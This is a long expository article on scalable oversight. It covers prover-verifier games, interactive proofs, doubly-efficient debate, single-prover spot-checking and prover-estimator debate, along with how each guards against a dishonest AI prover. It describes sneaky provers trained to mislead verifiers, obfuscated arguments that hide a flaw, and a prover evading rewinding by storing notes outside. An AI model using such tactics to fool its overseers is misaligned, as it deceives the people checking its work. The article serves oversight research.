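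The verifier's size also mattered. Training went well when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. Training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, and the verifier didn't become any harder to fool when the two had equal power. The researchers suspect that a very small verifier can't follow the solutions at all, and that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that closely resembles it. But they couldn't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

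### Translating a finished solution

Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding the tax by letting one model solve the problem by any method, then training another to rewrite its solution in a form that can be checked. This would also spare the solver's own reasoning from pressure to look convincing. They thought such pressure might encourage a model to hide its intentions.

Kim and Lee built what they call a decoupled prover-verifier game. They first train a solver for correctness, then stop training it. A faithful translator rewrites each of its solutions without changing the final answer, even when that answer is wrong. A sneaky translator receives the correct answer and writes a convincing case for a different one. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, whichever translator wrote them.

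Their theorem concerns the game in which the verifier commits first. It states that the players are at an equilibrium if and only if the following three conditions hold:

- The faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer.
- The verifier accepts the faithful translator's solution whenever it is correct.
- The verifier rejects every possible incorrect solution.

Completeness is less demanding here than in the earlier game because the translator doesn't have to be right about every problem. But the proof still assumes that some verifier could perfectly separate correct solutions from incorrect ones.

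Kim and Lee tested the game on school mathematics using Llama 2, a small language model from 2023. The solver answered 57.0% of test problems correctly. The faithful translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, and the translated solutions scored 56.9%. A prover trained in the ordinary game scored 22.3%.

This comparison may overstate the translator's advantage. A translator that has learned to copy the solver's final answer will necessarily match the solver's accuracy. And as Kim and Lee acknowledge, the prover in the ordinary game could not reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of its low score. The translations generally became shorter and more structured, but nobody tested whether people found them easier to check. Using a translator therefore removes the loss of accuracy, but the study does not establish that it preserves the gain in legibility.

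### Letting the verifier ask questions

A single message limits what a verifier can learn. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) let the verifier question the prover over several rounds. In one task, the verifier had to decide whether two small networks of points were the same network with the points rearranged. It could pick a random point in one network and ask the prover to find its counterpart in the other, which a capable prover can always do if the networks match. A verifier that could ask questions learned to recognise matching networks almost perfectly, while one that could only read a single message gained nothing from the prover.

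In theory, a verifier can check much harder problems if it can question the provers. Anil and colleagues' game, which allows one message and no error, handles only problems in NP. With questioning, a single prover is enough to reach PSPACE, the same class as debate, and two provers that can't communicate with each other reach NEXP.

Random questions leave a small chance that a false claim gets through. Hammond and Adam-Day proved that Anil and colleagues' equilibrium result can fail once the rules allow such errors. Their counterexample has four possible inputs, one much more common than the rest. The verifier minimises its average loss by handling the common input well, even though it then accepts too many false claims about the rare ones. Hammond and Adam-Day fixed this by scoring the verifier on its loss on the worst input instead of its average loss. With that change, a prover and verifier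 form a valid proof system if and only if they are at an approximate equilibrium of the game in which the verifier commits first.

Worst-case performance is hard to train for because nobody can try every input. In a more realistic experiment, Hammond and Adam-Day took human-written Python programs and planted a subtle bug in half of them, typically by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o acted as the prover and the smaller GPT-4o mini as the verifier. The best protocols, which let the verifier question one or two provers, improved accuracy by about 11% over a verifier trained alone. But a later change to the training method made the lone verifier much more accurate, so the gap was partly due to a weakness in its original training.

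### Untrained models that know when to abstain

The question-and-answer format can also be useful without any training. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) used it to decide whether a system should report an answer or abstain. The prover answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five separate claims. The verifier can accept, reject, or challenge whichever claim looks most suspicious. The system reports an answer only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it.

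One test of this approach used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as the verifier. The system reported answers to 77% of the questions, and 84.2% of those answers were right. On the questions it withheld, the prover was right only 52.2% of the time. The verifier's acceptance was therefore evidence that an answer was right, but a simpler method did better. Asking Sonnet each question eight times and reporting only unanimous answers gave 91.5% accuracy on 72% of the questions, though it took eight model calls per question instead of about three. The two methods often made different mistakes, and when both approved an answer, it was right 96.3% of the time.

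On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder collection of expert questions, only 15.2% of the accepted answers from the same pair were right, about seven percentage points below the rate for the rest. Sedoc and colleagues think Haiku challenged the claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't evaluate. With GPT-5.5 as the prover and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the verifier, 59.0% of accepted answers were right, against 31.0% of the rest. The method also assumes that the prover is honestly defending its best answer.

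Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, drop that assumption and make a person the verifier. They prove a limit on how often the person will accept a false claim, whatever the prover does. The proof requires each check to have a known chance of exposing a false claim, which choosing what to check at random can provide. Other single-prover schemes treat human judgements as correct by definition, but this one allows for human mistakes.

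Suppose a tenth of the entries in a long conference schedule contain conflicts. If the organiser checks 29 entries at random, the chance that all of them are conflict-free is less than 5%. But if the organiser misjudges one entry in a hundred, a perfect schedule has only about a 75% chance of passing all 29 checks. Extra checks therefore improve soundness but reduce completeness.

### How the game differs from debate

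| | Debate | Prover-verifier game |
|---|---|---|
| Does the judge learn? | It can stay fixed, or learn to predict people's verdicts | Yes, including from solutions that fooled earlier versions of it |
| Must someone know the correct answers during training? | No, the judge's verdict sets the reward | Yes, to train the verifier and sometimes the prover |
| Does one side have to mislead? | Not in the original design, though experiments often give one side a false answer | Yes, whenever the prover is sneaky or must argue for a false claim |
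| What happens without an answer key? | Training can continue, but it rewards whatever persuades the judge | The verifier can't train directly and must rely on what it learned from other tasks |

The answer key allows a verifier to learn from its mistakes. When the sneaky prover gave 75 as the age of Shawna's father, a program compared it with the correct answer, 45, and the solution was added to the next verifier's training data, labeled incorrect. In a debate without an answer key, a judge who believes a lie rewards the liar, and nothing in the game corrects the judge. Kirchner and colleagues hope that verifiers trained on many subjects with known answers will also work on subjects without them, but they used only one dataset and didn't test this.

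Researchers could create drug reviews with known flaws by taking thorough reviews and deleting an unfavourable trial from half of them, much as Hammond and Adam-Day planted bugs in programs. But the verifier would still see only the review, and a sneaky prover would have an incentive not to mention the missing trial. The verifier in the mathematics experiment saw one solution at a time and never heard from an opponent, which is why Kirchner and colleagues compare their setup to consultancy. Their sneaky prover exposes weaknesses in the verifier during training but, unlike a debate opponent, doesn't look for flaws in the particular review a hospital needs to judge.

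The game might still help if the review's author learned from it to provide something the verifier can check, such as a log of every registry search. The verifier could then repeat a few randomly chosen searches. This would require access to the registry but little skill at searching.

Requiring one side to mislead has drawbacks. In the mathematics experiment, a single network played both the helpful and the misleading role, so training it to be helpful also gave it practice at subtle deception. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that provers trained to mislead AI verifiers could become better at manipulating people. However, Kirchner and colleagues think the sneaky solutions could also be used to train models that find flaws.

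### Is a learned verifier still simple?

Kirchner and colleagues' verifier is not an agent by any of the three tests of how agentic a judge is. It reads a finished solution and returns a score, and its training depends only on how it scores solutions with known answers. Hammond and Adam-Day's verifier chooses what to examine by deciding what to ask, and its training reinforces questions that lead to correct verdicts, but its questions affect only the conversation. Sedoc and colleagues' verifier also chooses which claim to challenge, although it has no special training for the role. A verifier that picks its checks at random needs less judgement, since a fixed rule can make the choice.

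It is harder to tell whether training rewards anything beyond the present verdict, because of the order of play. A verifier that commits first benefits from choosing a strategy that influences the prover's later behavior, which myopic training is supposed to avoid rewarding. Hammond and Adam-Day describe a training method in which each update to the verifier accounts for how the prover will change in response, but they didn't use it in their experiments. Kirchner and colleagues' loop avoids the problem because each new verifier starts from the same weights and learns only from solutions that already exist. The loop, rather than the verifier's reward, ensures that the next verifier is trained on the prover's latest tricks.

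A verifier can pass all three tests and still not be simple, because its rule for accepting a solution is spread across the weights of a neural network. That rule may have little to do with correctness. In the mathematics experiment, most of the helpful prover's solutions were right and most of the sneaky prover's were wrong, so the verifier could have scored well just by recognising each prover's style. Kirchner and colleagues trained a very small classifier to guess which prover had written a solution. It was almost always right by the end of the first round but did little better than chance in the last, so the verifier could no longer rely on such an easy shortcut. The final verifier also withstood several new attacks better than earlier versions had, but the researchers could not test it against every possible sneaky prover.

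## How few checks a judge needs to make

Complexity theorists fix the judge's procedure in advance and prove what it guarantees, rather than training a verifier and then testing it. They can then count how many human judgements the procedure uses, which matters because expert time is expensive.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues counted these checks in 2023 by treating human judgement as an oracle, which in complexity theory is a black box that answers a question in one step without revealing how. Asking a person whether a clause is ambiguous counts as one query, as does a web search, a sensor reading or a look at a trial registry. The rest of the task is an ordinary procedure, such as a set of written instructions, that consults the oracle when necessary.

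The debaters can consult the oracle too, but the AI system answers their queries by predicting what a person would say. A person has to answer only the judge's queries, so the number of human judgements in a training debate is the number of queries the judge makes. After training, no person takes part, and users accept the first debater's answer unless the second points out a flaw.

### Why a black box defeats a single prover

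IP = PSPACE is the theorem that a verifier can check any claim in PSPACE by questioning a single prover. Its proof turns logic into arithmetic. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). The verifier can then substitute numbers other than 0 and 1 for the variables.

Suppose a prover falsely claims that the formula "x₁ and x₂ and … and x₂₀" is never true. It is true for one of the 1,048,576 combinations of true and false, so a verifier that tried combinations at random would almost certainly miss that one. Written as arithmetic, the formula is the product of its 20 variables. If the verifier picks 20 random numbers below a prime near a million, multiplies them and takes the remainder after dividing by that prime, the result is zero only if one of the numbers was zero. One check therefore exposes the false claim about 99.998% of the time.

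This trick doesn't work on human judgement. A person can say whether clause 14 of a contract is ambiguous. But if a computer stores the clause as 0s and 1s, nobody can say whether it would be ambiguous with 7,312 as its third digit. IP = PSPACE is false for computations that consult certain black boxes, known as oracles. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) cites a stronger result from 2025, which rules out any single-prover method that efficiently checks every computation with an oracle. If a conclusion depends on a thousand judgements all being right, and the prover has lied about one, the verifier may have to check them all to find the lie.

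A competing prover can name the false judgement, and the judge checks that one. This requires no arithmetic, so the PSPACE theorem for debate holds whatever the black box contains. But that theorem allows the honest debater unlimited computation.

### Checking one disputed step

Doubly-efficient debate removes that allowance. Its definition tracks the honest debaters' running time, the judge's running time and the number of oracle queries the judge makes. The honest side must win more than half the time whether the claim is true or false, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

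Doubly efficient debate formalizes the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A debate is doubly efficient if the honest debaters need only polynomial time and the judge needs far less. The judge's time may grow at most linearly with the length of the input and of a single query. The number of queries the judge makes must grow more slowly than the input, and ideally not at all.

The simplest theorem assumes that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. For a procedure that takes T steps and uses S units of memory, the honest debaters need time roughly proportional to T log T, and the judge needs time roughly proportional to S log T. The judge queries the oracle a constant number of times, however large T is.

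The proof uses the same halving method as the PSPACE theorem, except that the judge may need to ask a person one question to check the last step. Bob can tell which half is false by running the procedure himself, which is now feasible because T is polynomial.

A second protocol is simpler. It uses cross-examination, which in this version also lets the judge read selected parts of a long record:

1. Alice writes out every step of the procedure, including each answer she expects from the oracle.
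2. Bob names a step he considers wrong and the parts of the record it depends on.
3. The judge reads only those parts and checks whether the step follows from them. If it does, Alice wins.

If every step in Alice's record followed from the earlier ones, the record would end in the right answer. So if her answer is wrong, the record contains a bad step, which Bob can find by running the procedure. If her record is right, any step Bob names will pass. The judge's time is now proportional to the length of one query times log T, and no longer depends on how much memory the procedure uses.

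### A contract with a reason for every clause

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of an AI system that drafts laws or contracts, where small errors can be costly. They cite news reports of misplaced commas that lost companies and governments millions of dollars. But if experts had to read a whole contract to produce one training label, training would be far too expensive.

Suppose a contract has 400 clauses and Alice writes ten sentences to justify each clause. For every sentence, she names the clauses and earlier sentences it relies on. Bob disputes one of her 4,000 sentences, in which she claims that clause 212, which makes the supplier liable for damage caused by "staff", covers subcontractors because of how clause 9 defines the word. The judge reads the sentence and the two clauses, sees that clause 9 limits "staff" to employees, and rules against Alice. If the contract were ten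 times as long, Bob would have ten times as much to examine, but the judge would still read only those three passages.

This efficiency requires the debaters to produce the whole argument, in a form that a careful person could check in full given enough time. The theorem doesn't cover, for example, an AI system that prefers a certain wording because of a pattern across a million contracts but can't break its reasoning into steps that a person could follow.

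Even an argument that people can follow may be too long to write out. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) considers arguments in which each claim rests on q smaller claims, each of those rests on q more, and so on for d levels. Doubly-efficient debate needs only one human judgement here, but the time it takes grows like qᵈ. With q = 99 and d = 5, the bottom level alone has about 9.5 billion claims. Recursive protocols avoid writing out the whole argument, but they must deal with flaws that neither debater can find.

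The theorem also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately and that those judgements are correct. When the judge makes only one query, one mistaken answer can decide the case. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if the oracle is wrong about some questions.

### When people would disagree

Lawyers often disagree about whether a clause is ambiguous. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore also study a stochastic oracle, which answers each question at random with fixed probabilities, such as answering "ambiguous" 75% of the time. In a procedure with 10,000 steps, a liar could shift each probability by one part in 10,000. Each shift would be almost impossible to detect on its own, but together they could change the result substantially.

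To rule this out, they assume that the procedure is K-Lipschitz. This means that if no oracle probability changes by more than δ, the probability that the procedure answers yes changes by less than K × δ. When K is small, small errors can't build up. The number of queries the judge makes grows in proportion to K², so the method saves effort only if K is much smaller than the square root of T.

At each step, Alice states the probability that the oracle answers yes. She and Bob then each supply a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two and keep only the fractional part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. If the result is no larger than Alice's probability, the answer at that step is yes. The result is random as long as one of them picks at random, so neither debater can steer it. Bob can stop at any step and challenge Alice's probability. The judge then samples the oracle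 many times and rules for Alice if the share of yes answers is close to the probability she stated.

One of their examples is a review of whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher's instructions exclude studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice excludes a study and predicts that three-quarters of people would see such a flaw in it. If Bob challenges this, human raters judge whether the study has a clear flaw, and Alice wins if about three-quarters of them say it does. She would win even if those raters were wrong about the study, because she only has to predict their answers.

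In another version, the researcher supplies only the question. Alice proposes a plan and justifies it, and the procedure becomes "check that every step of the plan is clearly correct, then carry it out". Bob can dispute the plan as well as its execution. This makes the method more useful for open-ended work, provided people can recognise a bad justification.

The number of queries doesn't depend on the length of the procedure, but it can be very large. With K = 1, the published protocol has the judge sample the oracle about 20 million times to settle one challenge. The proof isn't optimized to keep this number low. A procedure with K = 1 that is right two-thirds of the time can tolerate errors of up to a sixth in every oracle probability, and estimating a probability to within a tenth takes only about 100 answers. A protocol designed to use fewer samples might therefore need hundreds of answers,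 which would still require a panel of people.

### How much the judge has to read

In 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits a judge must read from the question and the debate combined to be sure of the right verdict.

Alice and Bob debate the result of a computation built from a million logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one he says is wrong. The judge reads the gate's number, which takes about 20 bits, then its output and two inputs, for a total of 23 bits in a debate more than a million bits long. In general, the judge reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits for a computation with s gates.

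The same method works for the judge's own computation. A judge might otherwise have to process the whole debate to reach a verdict. Alice can write out every step that the judge's program would take, and Bob can name a step she got wrong for the judge to check. So whenever debate with a polynomial-time judge can solve a problem, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question.

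No debate can work with many fewer checks than this. A judge that reads ℓ bits, choosing each one based on those before it, can reach at most 2ˡ different bits across all possible runs. If the answer can depend on any of the n bits in the question, the judge must be able to reach all of them, so ℓ must be at least log₂ n. For a million-bit question, that is about 20. A judge that chooses bits at random and errs up to a third of the time must still read at least log₂ n − 3 bits.

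Twenty bits hold about as much information as a six-digit number, so most of what the judge reads is the location of the disputed step. But Alice can write out the judge's steps only if the judge is a program she can inspect, and nobody can list the steps by which a lawyer decides that a clause is ambiguous. The results also assume debaters with unlimited computing power and leave out queries to human judgement, and the researchers have not tested them with real models. In theory, the amount a judge must read need not limit debate, but we can't work out from the theorems how many minutes a person would need.

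### Doing without the opponent

Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two equally capable AI systems, one of which must be truthful, with a real incentive to oppose each other. They show that a single untrusted prover is enough under either of two conditions.

One condition is that the computation be robust. A computation is ε-robust if its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. To get a false result accepted, a prover must then lie about more than that fraction, so random checks are likely to catch a lie. Their most efficient protocol for this case has three main steps:

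1. The prover records every oracle question and answer in the computation, then sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record. This prevents the prover from changing the record later.
2. The prover uses an established cryptographic method to show that the recorded answers lead to the claimed result. The verifier doesn't need the oracle for this.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, asks the prover to reveal them, and checks their answers with the oracle.

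If more than a fraction ε of the answers are false, the chance of catching none of them is below e⁻², or about 14%. Reaching this bound at ε = 5% takes 40 checks, whether the record has a thousand entries or a billion. Repeating the process lowers the risk further. The cryptography protects only against cheats with limited computing power. Chen and colleagues also give protocols that work against cheats with unlimited computing power, but verification then takes longer as the computation grows.

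The other condition is that the oracle have algebraic structure. If its answers come from a low-degree polynomial, the verifier can query it at values other than 0 and 1. The trick behind IP = PSPACE then works again, and a single query at a random point is enough. Any database can be extended to such a polynomial, but the polynomial's value at a random point generally depends on every entry, so someone trustworthy has to compute it from the whole database. Nobody knows how to extend a lawyer's judgement in this way.

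*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fingerprint with rewinding, which is possible with an AI model but not with a human witness. The verifier saves the prover's state, asks about one entry, then restores the saved state and asks about another. The prover can't adjust its second answer to fit the first because it has no memory of the first question. This method works for robust computations, needs no cryptography and resists even cheating provers with unlimited computing power.

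The researchers tested the protocol using a digit classifier with the same design as the judge in the original debate experiment. The computation ran the classifier on up to 67 million different sets of six pixels from one image and determined whether most of its guesses were a particular digit. The verifier typically had to check only about 76 guesses, with less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a false result. For the largest computations, the prover took about 60 times as long as running the computation directly. The researchers had selected images on which the vote was robust, so the test doesn't show how common robust tasks are. The guarantee fails if the prover can store notes somewhere the verifier doesn't rewind, as an AI agent with access to outside files might.

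### Which tasks a judge can spot-check

Chen and colleagues think robustness is a natural assumption when the oracle is a person, because people make mistakes and a conclusion that a few mistakes would overturn isn't very meaningful. They also suggest making tasks more robust by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. They leave open which realistic tasks are robust enough.

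In an example from Li and colleagues, a claim counts as true if most of the 99 papers on a subject support it. If Alice says that 66 do, she must have misreported at least 17 for the claim to be false. If she says that 50 do, the claim could be false because of a single misreported paper. Based on the same reasoning, the table shows how many random checks other tasks need for a 95% chance of finding a lie if the prover tells as few as possible.

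| Claim | Fewest lies needed | Random checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Most of 99 papers agree, and Alice counts 66 | 17 of 66 | 10 |
| Most of 99 papers agree, and Alice counts 50 | 1 of 50 | 48 |
| All 400 clauses of a contract are sound | 1 of 400 | 380 |
| The same, by majority vote of five people on each clause | 3 of 2,000 | 1,263 |
| None of 2,000 uncited registry entries is a relevant trial | 1 of 2,000 | 1,900 |

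Spot checks can therefore work for literature counts, surveys and averages, as long as the margin is wide. They don't work for a contract if one bad clause is enough to make it unacceptable. Asking five people about each clause protects against honest mistakes scattered across the contract, but a dishonest prover can put all its lies into one clause. Spot checks are also unsuitable for the drug review's claim to have omitted nothing important, because a single important omission would make it false.

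The single-prover methods also require the verifier to know in advance what computation the prover should perform. Chen and colleagues leave open how to check tasks that people don't know how to do.

For the contract, an opponent who already knows which clause is bad reduces 380 checks to one, but somebody still has to find that clause. Li and colleagues prove a lower bound on the total queries that a judge and an honest opponent must make when human judgement is a black box. To reach a verdict on the 400 clauses that is right 95% of the time, they need at least 360 queries between them, whatever the rules of the debate. Doubly-efficient debate is consistent with this bound because Bob makes nearly all the queries by predicting what a person would say. A fragile claim like this one therefore needs an opponent who will examine almost every clause and accurately predict a person's judgement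 of each.

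## Flaws that neither debater can find

Some false arguments have a flaw that takes more computation to find than either debater has, unlike a bad clause in a contract, which an opponent can find by checking every clause. Barnes and Christiano described this problem in *Debate update* in 2020, after encountering it in physics debates their group was running with human debaters.

By then, the group's rules dealt with evasion and shifting meanings. But a dishonest debater could still make a long argument in which nearly every step was true. The honest debater knew that the conclusion was wrong but couldn't say which step to attack. Barnes and Christiano called these obfuscated arguments, and as far as they could tell, someone could build one for every physics question they were studying.

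### A composite number with no factor to show

Finding out that a number is composite is much easier than finding its factors. If an odd number p is prime, dividing 2ᵖ⁻¹ by p leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 64, so 91 can't be prime, but this calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 7 and 13. The Miller–Rabin test refines this idea and works quickly on numbers with hundreds of digits. Nobody knows a comparably fast way to factor such numbers on an ordinary computer.

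Barnes and Christiano's example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime, though she and Bob both know from the Miller–Rabin test that it is not. She divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob has to name the one range that does, but he can only guess. Alice then divides the range he names into ten again. After about 300 rounds they reach a single number, which has less than a one in 10³⁰⁰ chance of being the factor. The judge divides RSA-2048 by it, finds a remainder and rules for Alice.

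Giving the search to debaters helps only when their search succeeds. When Alice miscounted the primes up to 100, Bob won because he could count the primes in each half himself. Here the judge follows the same procedure and makes no mistakes, but Bob doesn't find the flaw, so the lie goes undetected.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate reaches only MA without the unlimited computation that the PSPACE theorem allows. MA is roughly NP with a judge who may toss coins, so in practice debate is limited to arguments short enough for the debaters to write out in full.

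They didn't expect this example to fool anyone. Bob could point out that the proof behind the primality test is much easier to check than the factoring problem. If the proof contained a mistake, Alice should be able to show where, whereas nobody would expect Bob to find a factor. The physics arguments offered no similar clue that something was wrong.

### How to build one

Barnes and Christiano describe how to build an argument whose flaw neither debater can find. Suppose Alice has to defend a false conclusion, F. She picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, as far as either debater can tell. She then claims that A is true, and that if A is true, so is F. If A is true, the second claim is false. If A is false, the first claim is false and the second is true, because in logic "if A then F" is true whenever A is false. Exactly one of the two claims is therefore wrong,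 but Bob doesn't know which.

Alice can defend each claim the same way, using a new uncertain statement each time. She then has four claims, one of which is false. After ten rounds, she has 1,024 claims, and still only one is false. A judge who checks one at random will find it true 99.9% of the time.

An honest argument of the same size would pass every check, but a judge who makes only a few checks can't tell the two apart. A dishonest opponent can also attack the honest argument as Bob attacks the false one, by insisting that there must be a mistake somewhere. The honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano mapped out had around 30 points each, with less than half of the argument expanded. Where these arguments ended, the two sides disagreed at most over whether something was about 100% or 96% certain. To side with the honest debater, a judge often needed to be at least 99% sure,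 which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

The honest debater also can't always explain how they know the answer. A physicist may distrust an approach because similar ones have turned out badly, but a layperson can't check that experience step by step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post, describes a related difficulty for AI systems. A calculation that is short for the system can become too long to write out when a person must be able to judge every step. That rules out doubly-efficient debate, so the debaters have to explore one part of the argument at a time, which lets Alice hide a flaw.

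### Asking for probabilities instead of a flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives the opponent an easier job. Bob, now called the estimator, says how likely the subclaims are to be true instead of having to name the false one. Alice, the prover, has to say where he is wrong. If neither of them can find the flaw, Bob wins.

A version of the paper dated July 2026 corrects an error in the original main theorem. Its rules are as follows:

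1. Alice answers yes or no to the question, and Bob gives his probability that the answer is yes. Alice receives a small payoff if a random draw from Bob's probability matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right. She splits the claim into q subclaims and an agreed rule for combining them, such as "the claim is true if most of these are".
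3. Bob gives a probability for every possible combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities picks one combination, and the agreed rule turns it into an answer to the current claim. Alice gains if this answer differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice chooses a subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and the debate returns to step 2.
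6. After d splits, a human judgement settles the last subclaim. Alice again gains or loses according to whether Bob's probability was wrong in the direction she said.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes rise by a fixed factor each round, and in the last round human judgement replaces Bob's probabilities.

The correction concerns which probability Bob must defend in the next round. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) summarised the 2025 rules for the AI Alignment Forum. Under those rules, Bob's estimate for a subclaim could depend on whether the earlier subclaims were true. The 2026 rules use the subclaim's marginal probability, its overall chance of being true across all the combinations.

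### Ten subclaims and one hidden flaw

Under these rules, Bob can answer Alice's argument about RSA-2048 without finding a factor. He says that exactly one of her ten subclaims is false and that all ten are equally likely to be the false one, so each has a 90% chance of being true.

Every draw from Bob's probabilities includes one range with a factor. This agrees with his opening estimate of a 0% chance that the number is prime, so Alice gains nothing in step 4. This result depends on Bob giving probabilities for combinations of subclaims. If he had given each of the ten subclaims a separate 90% probability, all ten would come out true in 35% of draws, and Alice could exploit the contradiction with his opening estimate.

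Alice must now choose a subclaim. Suppose a person will judge it directly. If she says 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. Since she can't tell which range contains the factor either, her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Saying 90% is too high reverses the signs and also averages zero. If she instead splits the chosen range into ten more, Bob gives each part a 99% chance of containing no factor, and she does no better.

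If Alice did know where the factor was, she could point to one of the other ranges every time and collect 0.1, so Bob is safe only if he knows about as much as she does. In the comments on the forum post, Irving wrote that the method needs some "B knows what A knows" invariant. Developers might satisfy it by using similar models for both roles and letting Bob see Alice's reasoning. Irving doesn't expect it to hold if Alice is a stronger or very different model.

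### Arguments that can survive some doubt

To keep Bob from defeating true claims by spreading doubt in the same way, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require an honest prover's argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if the main claim has at most a ρ × ε probability of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an ε probability of being wrong.

They illustrate this with the claim that most studies find a drug effective. Suppose two-thirds do. To overturn the majority, Bob would have to discredit a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. He could say that a random quarter of the favourable studies are wrong, without saying which. Each favourable study would then have a 25% chance of being wrong, and the main claim would have a 100% chance. The second figure is four times the first, so ρ is 4.

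The same calculation gives ρ for other claims. The last column shows the payoff the main theorem guarantees an honest prover when the debate has three splits, all with the same ρ.

| Claim | ρ | Guaranteed payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Most of a large set of studies are favourable, and all of them are | 2 | 1/16 |
| The same, but two-thirds are | 4 | 1/256 |
| The same, but 60% are | 6 | 1/1,296 |
| The same, but 55% are | 11 | 1/14,641 |
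| All 400 clauses of a contract are sound | 400 | about 1 in 26 billion |

An honest prover can secure these payoffs because the stakes rise by a factor of ρ each round. With ρ = 4 and three splits, the opening payoff is at most 1/256, and the later rounds have stakes of 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and 1. If Alice's claim is true and Bob gives it a 0% chance, he saves himself 1/256.

If he then gives honest probabilities for her subclaims, they contradict his 0%, and Alice wins 1/64. To stay consistent, he has to be wrong by at least a quarter on some subclaim, and Alice picks that one. If he tells the truth in the next round, he loses a quarter of the 1/16 at stake, which is again 1/64. He can keep passing a smaller error down to the next round, but in the last round a human judges his answer, which is off by at least 1/64, and the stakes are 1. He loses four times what he saved, whichever round he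 stops lying in.

### What the theorem guarantees and what it costs

The completeness half of the theorem covers claims with a ρ-stable breakdown in which the prover can answer every subclaim correctly. For these claims, however much computing power the estimator has, an honest prover's average payoff is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the number of splits.

The soundness half applies to any prover, including one that uses unstable or obfuscated arguments. For each prover strategy, some estimator strategy holds the prover's average payoff to at most s/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η, where s is the share of questions the prover answers correctly and η is a margin that the estimator can shrink by using more computation. The prover therefore does best by answering correctly. With ρ = 4 and three splits, a prover that is always right can earn 1/256, while one that is right 60% of the time can earn only about 1/427 plus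 the margin.

The gap between a prover that is always right and one that is right 90% of the time is only 1/2,560, while a single last-round judgement can be worth nearly 1. Developers would need many debates to detect this gap, though fewer than if Bob named subclaims at random. With ten subclaims per split, random choices would find a single hidden flaw in one debate out of 1,000. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal instead grows with ρᵈ, which is 64 in the drug example.

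The estimator's work is a bigger problem. The proof bounds it by a quantity proportional to q × 2³ᑫ × n × d²/η², where n is the length of the question. The work is measured relative to the prover's, because each step may consult the prover's strategy. The factor q × 2³ᑫ is 128 for two subclaims, about 164,000 for five and nearly 11 billion for ten. It grows exponentially because Bob has to consider every combination of true and false subclaims. If Alice made each of 99 drug trials a subclaim, the factor would exceed 10⁹¹, so the drug example illustrates stability well but would be infeasible to run in that form.

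This is an upper limit, and a good estimator might need far less, but training is not guaranteed to find one. The proof builds the estimator by repeatedly correcting its probabilities against the true answers, which nobody has for the questions that matter. The proof also covers only the average over many questions, and the payoff can favour the wrong side on any one of them. The method is therefore better suited to training a prover than to telling a hospital whether a particular drug review is sound.

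### Sampling instead of estimating

In October 2026, Li and colleagues removed much of this overhead for the same class of stable arguments. In their protocol, Alice marks each subclaim true or false. Bob can win at once by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on how the subclaims combine, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

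If Alice says that two-thirds of the papers on a subject support a false claim, Bob can pick one of those papers at random, with at least a 25% chance of choosing a misreported one. After three such splits, his chance of catching her is at least 1 in 64, and about 190 debates would raise this to 95%. The guarantee applies to each question separately. Each side's honest strategy works whatever the other side does.

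Bob only has to understand the structure of Alice's argument, not work out which papers she has misreported. For a simple majority, a short program could do his job, so the judge would not need to rely on a second powerful AI system to look for the flaw. Alice still has to know the answers, and the judge has to settle the last subclaim in every debate.

No set of rules can do much better, because the lower bound that requires 360 queries for the 400-clause contract applies here too. If every split has a ρ of at least 4, after three splits the judge and an honest opponent together need at least 58 queries to be right 95% of the time.

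### True claims that lose

Suppose Alice honestly claims that all 400 clauses of a contract are sound. Bob says that exactly one is bad but he doesn't know which, so he gives each clause a 99.75% chance of being sound. With ρ set to 4 and a single split, an honest Bob would concede 1/16 to her. Against this lie, she can earn at most 1/400, by pointing at any clause and saying that 99.75% is too low. Bob used the same strategy to defeat her false argument about RSA-2048, but here he is lying. In Li and colleagues' protocol, she would lose immediately because her claim is too sensitive.

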